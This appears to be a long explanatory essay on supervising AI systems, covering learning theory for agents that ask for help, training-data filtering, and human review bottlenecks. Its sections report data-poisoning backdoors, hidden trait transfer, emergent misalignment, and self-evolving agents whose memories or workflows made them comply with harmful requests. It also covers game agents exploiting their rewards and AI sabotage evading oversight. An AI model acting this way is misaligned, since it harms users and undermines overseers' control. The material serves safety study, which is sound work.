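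Kosoy's agent can approach the best possible performance even when its advisor is mediocre, whereas Plaut and colleagues guarantee only the mentor's level of performance. Its questions also quickly become rare. If the agent plans 10,000 times further ahead, the bound on the number of delegations rises only about tenfold, and the bound on the share of reward lost falls to about a tenth. But the proof covers only finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions, and both bounds get worse as the number of hypotheses grows. A research agent on the open web will rarely meet exactly the same situation twice, and nobody can list every hypothesis it might need.

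### The mentor that the proofs assume

These theorems deal mainly with coverage, one of the five conditions for successful supervision. They establish how many steps need a person's attention and how a learner can find those steps. They assume that most of the other conditions hold, above all that the mentor's judgement is sound.

A guarantee that a learner will do nearly as well as its mentor makes the learner safe only if the mentor is safe. Suppose the mentor's actions carry a one in 100,000 risk of catastrophe per step. Over a million steps, the mentor has about a 0.005% chance of avoiding catastrophe, and a learner with almost no regret relative to the mentor will almost certainly cause one too. Plaut, Zhu and Russell accept this limit, and think high-stakes uses should have a mentor who is almost always safe. If no such mentor exists, they think it may be better to avoid the application.

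The models of Plaut and colleagues also require the mentor to be consistent, because they treat the mentor as a fixed rule that gives one action for each situation. Real supervisors work in shifts, get tired and change their minds. If two doctors disagree about the same kind of case, there may be no policy in the learner's class that fits both answers, and the proof that the learner will seldom depart from the mentor no longer applies. Kosoy's agent and Mentee can cope with a mentor who sometimes chooses at random, but their initial hypotheses must also include a correct description of the mentor's behaviour.

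A learner that asks for help in unfamiliar situations also sends its mentor hard cases, because those situations will often be unfamiliar to the mentor too. A driver who takes over from an automated car in heavy snow may know what to do, but a scientist whose research agent asks whether to trust a result nobody has seen before may have no better idea than the agent. The models exclude this possibility because the mentor in them has a policy for every situation. A supervisor's record on ordinary cases could therefore be a misleading guide to how well the arrangement works.

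The models also assume that the mentor responds to the situation itself, but a real agent's supervisor usually has only the agent's description of it. Even if the research agent had asked about duplicate removal at the right moment, its question would not have helped if it didn't mention the unsuitable sample.

Finally, a learner can get help only if someone is available to answer. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that giving every AI system a human supervisor may become impractical as the number of systems grows. They study a learner that has no mentor and can either follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining earns no points and gives the learner no information, while acting can earn at most one point but can lose any amount.

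In some environments, a learner that always acts on its first step, without checking how unfamiliar the situation is, provably has infinite expected regret. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, even a cautious learner provably has no safe way to find out where acting would help, so it can only keep abstaining. An algorithm can take a middle course by exploring only near familiar situations. Its average regret falls to zero when the situations come from a fixed distribution.

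This can replace a mentor only where doing nothing is safe. An agent that writes code can usually leave a file alone, but a surgical robot in the middle of an operation or a car on a motorway can't safely do nothing.

### Knowing when to ask

The remaining assumption is that the learner recognises when it needs help. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) sets out a strict version of this requirement. For every input, the learner must either give an accurate answer or say "I don't know", after which it sees the right answer or a noisy observation of it. A single inaccurate answer makes the whole run a failure. The learner must keep the chance of failure below a chosen limit and say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

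The simplest such algorithm keeps a list of every hypothesis that fits the evidence so far. It answers when they all agree and says "I don't know" when they differ. The correct answer it then receives rules out at least one hypothesis, so with H hypotheses it asks at most H − 1 times. Li, Littman and Walsh give the example of a bar where one patron starts fights and another prevents them. With 20 patrons there are 380 possible pairs, so the learner can predict every fight after at most 379 questions. A learner that memorised each group of patrons separately might need more than a million.

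This method could have prevented the duplicate-removal mistake. The agent's experiment fitted both the hypothesis that removing duplicates never helps and the hypothesis that it helps only when there are many to remove. These predict different results for the second job, where the collection was full of duplicates. A learner that still considered both possible would therefore have stopped to ask, but one that had only ever considered the first would have gone ahead.

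The method's main weakness is that its guarantee of accurate answers requires the correct hypothesis to be on the learner's list from the start. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, add that efficient versions exist only for simple classes of hypotheses. They retell a parable about a neural network that appeared to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to distinguish sunny photographs from cloudy ones. A learner that kept both explanations would have asked about the first American tank in sunshine. Neural networks do not do this by default, and often give confident answers that the training data do not settle.

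Refusing to guess can also require a very large number of questions. Suppose a learner has to work out a rule of the form "yes only if all of certain conditions hold", with 40 possible conditions to choose from. If it is allowed to make mistakes, it can guess "no" when unsure and will be wrong at most 41 times. Li, Littman and Walsh show that if it must never be wrong, the number of questions it needs can grow as 2^(n/2) with n possible conditions, which is on the order of a million for 40. A company that wants its agent never to guess wrong may have to answer far more questions than it expected.

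Today's language models do not run any of these algorithms, so the theorems do not guarantee that a model told to ask when unsure will do so. They do show that asking can work under suitable conditions, and that occasional questions are not enough without those conditions. Determining whether current models ask at the right moments requires experiments.

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, removed or blurred three to five essential pieces of information in each of 300 programming and database tasks. Agents could recover a piece by asking a simulated human about it. Four leading models of the time solved 75–89% of the tasks within three attempts when they had all the information at the start, but 4–24% when they had to decide what to ask. On the database tasks, the models asked about 14% (GPT-5.3-Codex) to 61% (Claude Opus 4.6) of the gaps.

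Trinh and colleagues also found that many gaps become visible only after work has begun. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, it asked about only 11% of the gaps. An agent that must start work to discover what it doesn't know may do something irreversible before it asks. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model for asking good questions, both its questions and its results improved, including on the kind of task it had not trained on.

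Models can also ask for help when they should not. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, published in November 2026, tested seven models that could consult an expert in exchange for a penalty. All seven kept asking even when it guaranteed a lower score. At the highest penalty for waiting, rates of asking ranged from about 21% to 94%. Needless questions do no direct damage, but they use up attention that a supervisor needs for important ones.

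The ideal rule for asking is simple if a model knows how likely it is to be right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, show that it should hand a decision to a person whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − (cost of asking ÷ cost of an error)

If an error is four times as bad as asking for help, the learner should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%. If an error is 10,000 times as bad, that threshold rises to 99.99%. The eight models tested behaved as if they had very different thresholds. GPT-5-mini handed over half of its decisions when its accuracy was about 53%, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at about 91%. The models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

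DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained a small model to calculate expected losses before deciding. When the prompt stated how accurate a prediction was likely to be, the model made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of decision it had not trained on. When they removed that figure, the model made one up, and its success rate fell to about 84%. The decision rule was therefore much easier to teach than an accurate estimate of the model's own reliability. When errors are irreparable, that estimate has to be extremely accurate. A model that is right 99% of the time but estimates its accuracy at 99.99% will act without asking, and it will be wrong 100 times as often as its estimate implies.

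## Checking the material a system learns from

A supervisor who cannot rely on a model to ask for help at the right moment can act earlier by checking the material it learns from. If approving the material were enough to know what the model would learn, the supervisor would meet the condition of visibility before training began. Checking the material is most likely to work when the aim is to keep a model ignorant of a subject.

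### Leaving a subject out

Drexler (2015), in *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, proposed a way to oversee AI systems far more capable than people by controlling what they learn from, even if nobody could read their inner workings. An existing AI system would first build the most compact learner it could, one that could learn almost anything but held very few facts. People would then teach copies of this learner only what a particular job required, which Drexler called knowledge metering. However intelligent the learner was, it could not work out the vocabulary of Chinese from mathematics, because vocabulary is an accident of history. Specific plans for acting in the outside world depend on such facts too, so a machine that had learned only aircraft engineering would lack much of what it needed to make such plans. The supervisor would have to know what went into the system, but not how the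 system stored it.

Ten years later, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested a more modest version on ordinary language models. They wanted to produce models with little knowledge of biological weapons, and measured this with questions about related but harmless biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Software first searched every document for terms on a blocklist, and about 92% of the documents contained too few to need further checking. In the full version of the filter, a small language model trained on labelled examples then classified the rest. The strictest version removed every document the blocklist flagged, about 8% of the main training data. The filter used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

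The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing biology by training them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, but the models still resisted. Methods that suppress knowledge after training usually fail within a few hundred such steps. One stopped working even when the new training text had nothing to do with biology.

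This is good evidence that a supervisor can control some of what a model learns by controlling its training data. But filtering that data limits only what the model stores. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer, it used the passage well. An agent that can search the web could therefore find much of what the filter removed.

O'Brien and colleagues also suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, but less well for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. Other researchers had found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained with it.

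In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had another model rewrite thousands of biology papers with false information, expecting that training on the result would leave the filtered models even more ignorant. Although they had ordered every document for this purpose, scores on the dangerous subject often rose instead. They suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with biological language to exploit weaknesses in the test.

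In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot applied the same idea to hacking. It cut hacking material from the training data for its new model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, and the model scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. The model is in the three-trillion-weight class, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) linked the decision to limit its hacking ability to fears that increasingly autonomous AI could make cyberattacks much worse.

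The previous model had scored 33%, so the filter removed only about a sixth of the improvement. The effect was probably small because hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot had good reason to keep. A fact about a virus is easier to leave out than a skill made up mostly of other useful skills.

### Facts a model can work out for itself

Drexler warned of a further difficulty with his own proposal. A supervisor who limits the knowledge a system receives has to consider what the system could infer as well as what it reads, and for everyday knowledge about the world this "may be extraordinarily hard to judge".

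Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, showed that language models can make such inferences during training. They picked five large cities and gave each a meaningless label, such as "City 50337" for Paris. They then wrote about 5,000 training examples per city, each giving the distance or direction to some known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. A single distance narrows the location only to a circle on the map, but a few distances together determine it. After training, GPT-3.5 could often identify City 50337, its country and what people ate there, although none of the examples contained this information.

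Models in the same study estimated how biased a coin was after training on the results of single flips. They also wrote out the formula for a function after training only on pairs of inputs and outputs. A supervisor reading these examples one at a time would find nothing objectionable and no sign of what the model would learn from all of them together.

In this study, a supervisor who showed the model the documents before training and asked what follows from them would have underestimated what it could learn from training on them. GPT-3.5 did much worse with up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt, and no chance to reason in writing, than after training on thousands of them. Treutlein and colleagues did not try to get the best performance from the prompted model, so a more thorough check might do better.

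Treutlein and colleagues also call the ability unreliable. GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions, and the researchers left open whether models could infer anything as complicated as a laboratory method. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did not reconstruct the missing biology well enough to beat chance on the harder test. But those models were small, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task where Treutlein and colleagues compared them. A company that reuses a filtered collection for a more capable model should therefore test again for the missing knowledge, even if nobody has added any documents.

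### A few bad documents among a billion

Filters are meant to catch material that can be recognised by its subject. A supervisor also has to worry about data poisoning, in which someone deliberately plants documents in the training data. These documents may give the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data. This was reassuring because even a tiny percentage of the largest models' training text would be an enormous amount to plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. The documents were designed to create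 a harmless backdoor that made the model write gibberish after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained existing models further to add a backdoor that made them comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of bad ones needed.

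Suppose a supervisor looks for 250 bad documents in a collection of a billion by reading documents at random. The number of documents the supervisor must draw for a 95% chance of meeting at least one bad one is

ln(1 − 0.95) ÷ ln(1 − 250/1,000,000,000) ≈ 12 million

Reading 12 million documents at a minute each would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 years of full-time work for one person. The reader must also recognise a bad document, and someone who notices only one in ten of them would need about 1,000 years.

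Finding one bad document would also not remove the threat. Readers would have to find 150 of the 250 bad documents to bring the number down to 100, which failed in the experiment. That means reading about 600 million documents, which would take one person about 5,000 years.

Software can check every document in a training collection. O'Brien and colleagues ran their filter over the whole of theirs in about a day and a half on 80 processors. However, somebody has to describe what the software should look for, and attackers will not reveal what a new attack looks like. Souly and colleagues point out that the defender has the advantage of moving second, because the attacker must commit to the documents before anyone inspects them. If an investigator finds one planted document with an odd phrase in it, a text search for that phrase may turn up the rest.

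A supervisor who did not know the trigger would probably not detect the poisoning by testing the finished model. The poisoned models behaved normally without the trigger, and in further experiments they also behaved normally when given similar but incorrect triggers.

Souly and colleagues describe several limits to their results. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour to learn, and a more complex one might take more examples. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a similar backdoor. They also did not test whether a backdoor planted at the start would survive the safety training that companies do before releasing a model.

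### Lessons hidden in harmless-looking data

Companies increasingly train models on text that other models have written. Unlike a planted document, this text can be harmful to train on even if a perfect reader would find nothing bad in it.

In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on the numbers alone. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, against about 12% without the teacher's influence, as Particle.news reported in *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*. This effect, which Cloud and colleagues call subliminal learning, also occurred with a teacher that had learned to give harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed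 34 numbers with unpleasant associations from its lists.

Ordinary prose can carry such traits too. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) describes an experiment in which animal-loving teachers paraphrased sentences unrelated to animals. The researchers kept only faithful paraphrases, so a reviewer comparing them with the originals would have had no reason to reject them. Students trained on the paraphrases from a dolphin-loving teacher chose dolphins 19.1 percentage points more often than students of a neutral teacher. The difference was 11.1 points for eagles, between 2 and 3 for elephants and wolves, and too small to distinguish from chance for owls.

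Nobody can yet predict which traits will pass from teacher to student. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that teachers acquired a strong preference for each of six animals, but some of their students hardly changed. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the original finding in a smaller, publicly available model, with somewhat different numbers.

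The effect may also be narrower than it first seemed. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common shortcut that trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. If that is right, full training could be much less prone to the effect. OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether this explanation applies to the results with its models. According to Nature Asia's summary of the Cloud study, the mechanism remains unclear and a favourite animal is a very simple trait.

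The summary also includes the condition that teacher and student should be versions of the same model, such as GPT-4.1 teaching GPT-4.1. A supervisor may therefore learn more from a record of which model wrote the data, and what state it was in, than from reading the data.

Software can sometimes detect a trait that people cannot see. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) describes a method that uses a base model, which has been trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions. Given 30 number sequences from a model with a preference for owls and 30 from one with a preference for trains, the method distinguished them about 96% of the time. GPT-4.1 was right 68% of the time when prompted to judge the sequences directly.

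The method's success rate fell to 70% when the comparison was with a model that had no special preference. GPT-4.1 got 21% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also knew which trait they were looking for, which a supervisor usually will not know.

### When the same code teaches different lessons

A model may learn something much broader than its training examples seem to teach, even if the supervisor understands every example. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The trained model produced insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the paper (2026). It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none. When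 asked for philosophical reflections, it sometimes proposed that AI should enslave humanity.

Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. A competent programmer reviewing the training data would have spotted the flaws in the code and might have expected the model to write bad code, but nothing in the data mentioned enslaving anyone.

In a variation on the experiment, which Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on the same work, the training examples included an innocent reason for the flaws, such as a class on computer security. The wider misbehaviour did not appear. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as the code itself. This is the most important result for a supervisor, because a reviewer who checked only whether each program was secure would have reached the same verdict on both sets of examples.

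A small share of bad data may be enough to make a model dishonest on other subjects. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, found this effect when only 1–5% of the data was bad. Bad examples this common are much easier to find than 250 documents in a billion. If 1% of the examples are bad, about 300 random checks give a 95% chance of drawing at least one. It is harder to realise that a few wrong answers about one subject matter for all the others.

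Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that emergent misalignment is broad but uneven, with much worse answers to some questions than to others. They recorded the network's internal activity as it processed each test question before any narrow training, and could partly predict from this how well it would answer after that training. What a model learns seems to depend partly on the model itself, so a supervisor who examines only the data misses some evidence that looking inside the model may provide.

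### Agents that change themselves

In all these cases, somebody could at least look at the material before training. This is much harder when an agent produces its own lessons as it works. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (Jiang, 2026) describes a self-evolving agent as one that improves its lasting parts from its own experience, with no human input after the start. It must also do at least one of three jobs that people would otherwise do: choosing the goals, judging the results, or writing the updates.

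In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" to mean unintended and harmful changes in an agent that learns on its own. They looked for it in the agent's model, memory, tools and workflow.

An agent changes its model by training on material it has made itself. In a system called Absolute Zero, a single model invents programming exercises and learns by trying to solve them. Shao and colleagues compared several models before and after this kind of training, and all of them became less safe. When they repeated the training and tested two models every ten steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps. Safety declined even where the exercises contained nothing explicitly harmful. Another agent, which practised using a computer by concentrating on its own failures, began to carry out harmful instructions it had previously refused and stopped avoiding fraudulent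 websites.

An agent with a memory can change its behavior without any training. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent fix faults in ordinary software, a task any supervisor would approve, and write down the strategies that worked. After three rounds, they asked the agent to write harmful programs with its notes available. It refused 54.4% of these requests, down from 99.4% before it had the notes. The share of requests for which it produced a working harmful program rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

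Memories can also teach an agent to please people at someone else's expense. Shao and colleagues simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds and tested it every ten. Its behavior was steady until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the records, it had granted an unreasonable refund a few rounds earlier and received a high rating, and it then began treating refunds as the way to get high ratings. The note about that customer was accurate, so a supervisor checking the memory for false statements would have left it there, much as the research agent's supervisor accepted an accurate report about an unsuitable sample.

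In a larger test, Shao and colleagues wrote the memories themselves, covering sales, service, medicine and finance. Leading models with these memories acted against the interests of the user or the company in about 72% of cases on average. Without the memories, none of the models did anything unsafe in these cases. One medical agent, whose memories showed patients responding well to reassurance, told a person with a gunshot wound to breathe deeply. The researchers designed the memories to be tempting, so the result shows that memory can have this effect but not how often it will.

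A tool that an agent builds for one task can be unsafe in another. One agent built a reasonable tool for removing names, telephone numbers and similar details from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Shao and colleagues gave eight models 25 pairs of tasks, in which a tool built for the first task could be unsafe in the second. On average, the models acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. Sometimes the tool was flawed, and sometimes the model used a sound tool without the necessary checks. A supervisor who approves a tool when the agent builds it can catch flaws in the tool, but not a later failure to make those checks.

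Agents can also collect tools that other people have written. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked six models to turn the copies into tools. The model that refused most often did so only 7.3% of the time.

Finally, an agent can rearrange its workflow, the order and combination of steps by which it does a job. Shao and colleagues let a program improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, judging the workflow only by how well the agent solved ordinary programming problems. The winning workflow made three separate attempts at each problem and combined them into a final answer. The final step favoured detailed and complete answers, and when a request was harmful, the most detailed answer was often the most harmful one. Refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, even though the workflow itself looks harmless.

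### Repairing the damage

Shao and colleagues tried a simple repair for each kind of change. They gave the retrained model extra safety training, and they told the coding agent to treat its memories as references and use its own judgment. In the workflow, they gave the step that combined the answers an added instruction to pay attention to safety.

| What the agent changed | What the test measured | Before the change | After the change | After the repair |
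|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its model | Safe responses | Above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Its memory | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Its workflow | Refusals of harmful coding requests | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

All three repairs helped, but none fully restored the agent's original level of safety. The largest improvement was in how the agent handled outside tools. When Shao and colleagues told the most careful model to assess each project's safety first, its refusal rate rose from 7.3% to 69%, so it still accepted almost a third of the malicious projects. They also recommend scanning every new tool for flaws and having another model check it again before each new use, but they did not test this.

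Liu and colleagues tested more recent models in early 2026, and their results were not much more encouraging. Agents still picked up bad habits from memory and reused unsafe tools, and the researchers judged that reminders and instructions in the prompt gave only superficial protection. However, they saw no clear loss of safety among agents they followed on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents where each agent could absorb whatever the others posted.

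These experiments are small, and most measure how an agent responds to harmful requests. An agent that refuses fewer of them will not necessarily cause harm when nobody asks it to. But the results give supervisors good reason to test an agent's behaviour after it learns, as well as read what it has learned. Someone reading the refund note might well have approved it, but Shao and colleagues noticed the customer service agent's collapse because they asked it the same ten questions every ten rounds.

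Such tests have to continue for as long as the agent keeps changing, and they reveal only the failures that the questions cover. Drexler suggested a stricter policy of starting each task from the same saved copy of the system, so that it carries nothing over. This would have stopped the refund lesson from spreading, but the system would also lose the benefit of learning from experience. As a compromise, Drexler would let the system keep compact results such as theorems and circuit designs. People can check a theorem more easily than a habit, but few of the things a customer service agent learns will take that form.

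## The human time that supervision takes

Checking training data and repeatedly testing an agent both take people's time, so the condition of coverage gets harder to meet as a system produces more. In 2017, researchers used video games to measure how much human time it takes to check everything. Software companies now face a similar problem on a much larger scale, because AI writes code faster than people can read it.

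### Watching every frame

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, wanted an agent to learn by trial and error without a single catastrophic mistake. The human overseer decided which mistakes counted as catastrophic, meaning unacceptable even from a beginner. A self-driving car that is still learning may drive slowly, for example, but it must never hit a pedestrian. The researchers tested the idea on three Atari games, where nothing is at stake, so they made up a forbidden outcome for each. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level.

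For the first four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame of a slowed-down game. If the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person replaced it with a safe one before it reached the game, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers then paused the game, trained a second network, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and set it to err toward blocking too much. The Blocker then took over from the person for another 12 to 24 hours, with the game running at full speed.

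Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the person and then the Blocker oversaw them, the agents in Pong and Space Invaders caused none and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker also stopped an agent that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

Road Runner was only a partial success. Agents in this game tend to learn that dying at the right moment lets them repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn. The first Blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data probably contained too few similar examples for it to block this. The researchers went back through the 20,000 training frames, spent 20 minutes correcting their labelling mistakes,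 and trained the Blocker again. The final version cut deaths from five in every 1,000 frames to one in every 10,000, but never stopped them completely.

Saunders and colleagues also tried penalising agents for catastrophes without blocking them, and these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent avoided the forbidden zone, it no longer experienced the penalty for entering it, and its chance of choosing a catastrophic action could rise from one in a billion to 30%. A supervisor who leaves once the agent seems to have learned to avoid catastrophes may therefore leave too early.

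The Blocker made it possible for the person to leave after an afternoon. To estimate whether this would work elsewhere, the researchers used a simple formula:

human time = time per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes the Blocker must see

In Pong, the person needed 0.8 seconds for each observation, the agent attempted a catastrophe once in every 166 observations, and the Blocker needed about 120 examples. Multiplying these gives roughly 16,000 seconds, or 4.4 hours, of human time.

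The total was this low because the agent had not yet learned to avoid the forbidden zone and kept heading for it. Once it had learned, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations. If the researchers had started with an agent at that stage, collecting 120 examples of such attempts to teach a rule about one part of the screen would have taken 110 days without a break. Supervising a safer agent in this way takes more time because the person has to watch far more harmless behaviour to see each dangerous act.

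Other games would have taken more human time. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player explores a series of rooms and can die by walking off a ledge. Agents of the time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges, and Saunders and colleagues estimated that a person would need at least a year to watch those frames. At the 0.8 seconds per observation they measured in Pong, watching them would take about 11 years of full-time work.

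"Trial without Error" suggested several ways to reduce the human time needed, such as agents that look for catastrophes early in training and Blockers that learn from fewer examples. A person could also take breaks while the agent stays in familiar situations, but the rule for calling the person back must then never miss a new kind of catastrophe. A learner that asks for help faces the same requirement in learning theory. Learning algorithms have improved since 2017 and probably need fewer frames, but rare dangers still take a long time to observe.

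### Reading a training corpus

The estimate of more than 200,000 years to read ten trillion words is low for a current training collection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese model family, gives 33 trillion tokens as the amount of text used to train the larger of two models. *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) uses an approximation of 0.24 tokens per byte of prose, which makes a token about three quarters of an English word. At the same 250 words a minute, but with an ordinary working year of 2,000 hours, the steps are:

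1. 33 trillion tokens × 0.75 = 24.75 trillion words
2. 24.75 trillion words ÷ 250 = 99 billion minutes, or 1.65 billion hours
3. 1.65 billion hours ÷ 2,000 = 825,000 years of full-time work

The same calculation gives 375,000 years for 15 trillion tokens. These figures are approximate, partly because developers divide text into tokens differently. *Motif 3* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens by its developers' count, which would be more than 15 trillion by the other methods they compared. Training text also includes program code, which people read more slowly than prose, and may include some documents more than once.

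Reading even a 1% sample of the larger collection would take 8,250 people a year. Software can search the whole collection for anything people can describe, so human reading time matters most for work where nobody can describe in advance what a mistake would look like. This includes much of an AI company's code and research.

### Code that arrives faster than people can review it

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was adding to its software, up from a few percent before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this figure "is almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because counting lines measures quantity, not quality. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four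 times as much, which the company also thought was somewhat high.

More lines of code take longer to review, though, whether or not they are productive. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated the work would have taken a person four years. If reading a fix takes a tenth as long as writing one, reviewing them all would still take one person almost five months. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

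Supervisors of AI research face similar pressure. In one Anthropic project, people chose an open problem in AI safety and a way to score the results, and agents then spent a total of 800 hours on the problem, designing every experiment themselves. At OpenAI, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day in October. A researcher who spent eight hours a day only on review would have about ten minutes for each hour of an agent's work.

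Some people at these companies say they have already stopped keeping up. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These individual remarks do not show how common the experience is.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which a colleague usually reviews before it takes effect. By April 2026 the company had roughly reached the goal, and about 90% of pull requests carried its AI label.

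The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that software reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%, and most of the extra work that reviewers took on was approving pull requests without comment.

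If all these figures start from early 2025, the number of pull requests with a human comment rose by about two thirds, while the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. This happened because the total number of pull requests grew much faster than the reviewers' capacity.

The drop in human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence for the view that companies can safely relax human review of routine code. He et al. interpret it as evidence against a sudden decline, and caution that these measures miss many defects, as well as failures in use and code that has become harder to maintain. The company's label for AI-written code may also have favoured safer changes.

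Reversal rates would also be a poor measure of rare disasters. If one in 10,000 of the study's 196,212 pull requests had contained a dangerous flaw, there would have been only about 20 such requests, far too few to noticeably affect the overall rate even if people had found and reversed them all. Also, people can reverse a mistake only after they notice it.

The pattern extends beyond one company. Bodkin and colleagues examined publicly available AI projects from 224 organisations, comparing early 2024 with the period from late 2025 to mid-2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the later period. People still reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without detectable AI use, but they wrote only 46% as many comments per line of code as in early 2024. On pull requests with detectable AI use, they commented at 36% of the early 2024 rate.

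A contributor who submits 2.8 times as much code and receives 46% as many comments per line gets about 1.3 times as many comments in total. As at the company in the other study, the amount of code seems to have grown much faster than the attention reviewers gave it. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a person can read code carefully and find nothing to say. People also reviewed AI-written changes less often, by about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor.

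Human review declined most clearly among 42 accounts that use automation to submit hundreds of changes in a quarter. People reviewed about half of these accounts' pull requests in early 2024 and less than 30% later, or about 40% if the comparison includes only projects active throughout. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of 239 code reviewers, 77.8% reported having more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common.

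### A safety case that relied on review

When companies argue that a model is safe, they sometimes assume that enough review will happen. In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The safety case concluded that the model could not cause severe harm inside the company even if it had harmful goals. One step in the argument was that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled saboteurs among human employees, so to get past similar oversight, an AI system would need to be as good at hiding its actions as those saboteurs are. Tests suggested that Gemini was not.

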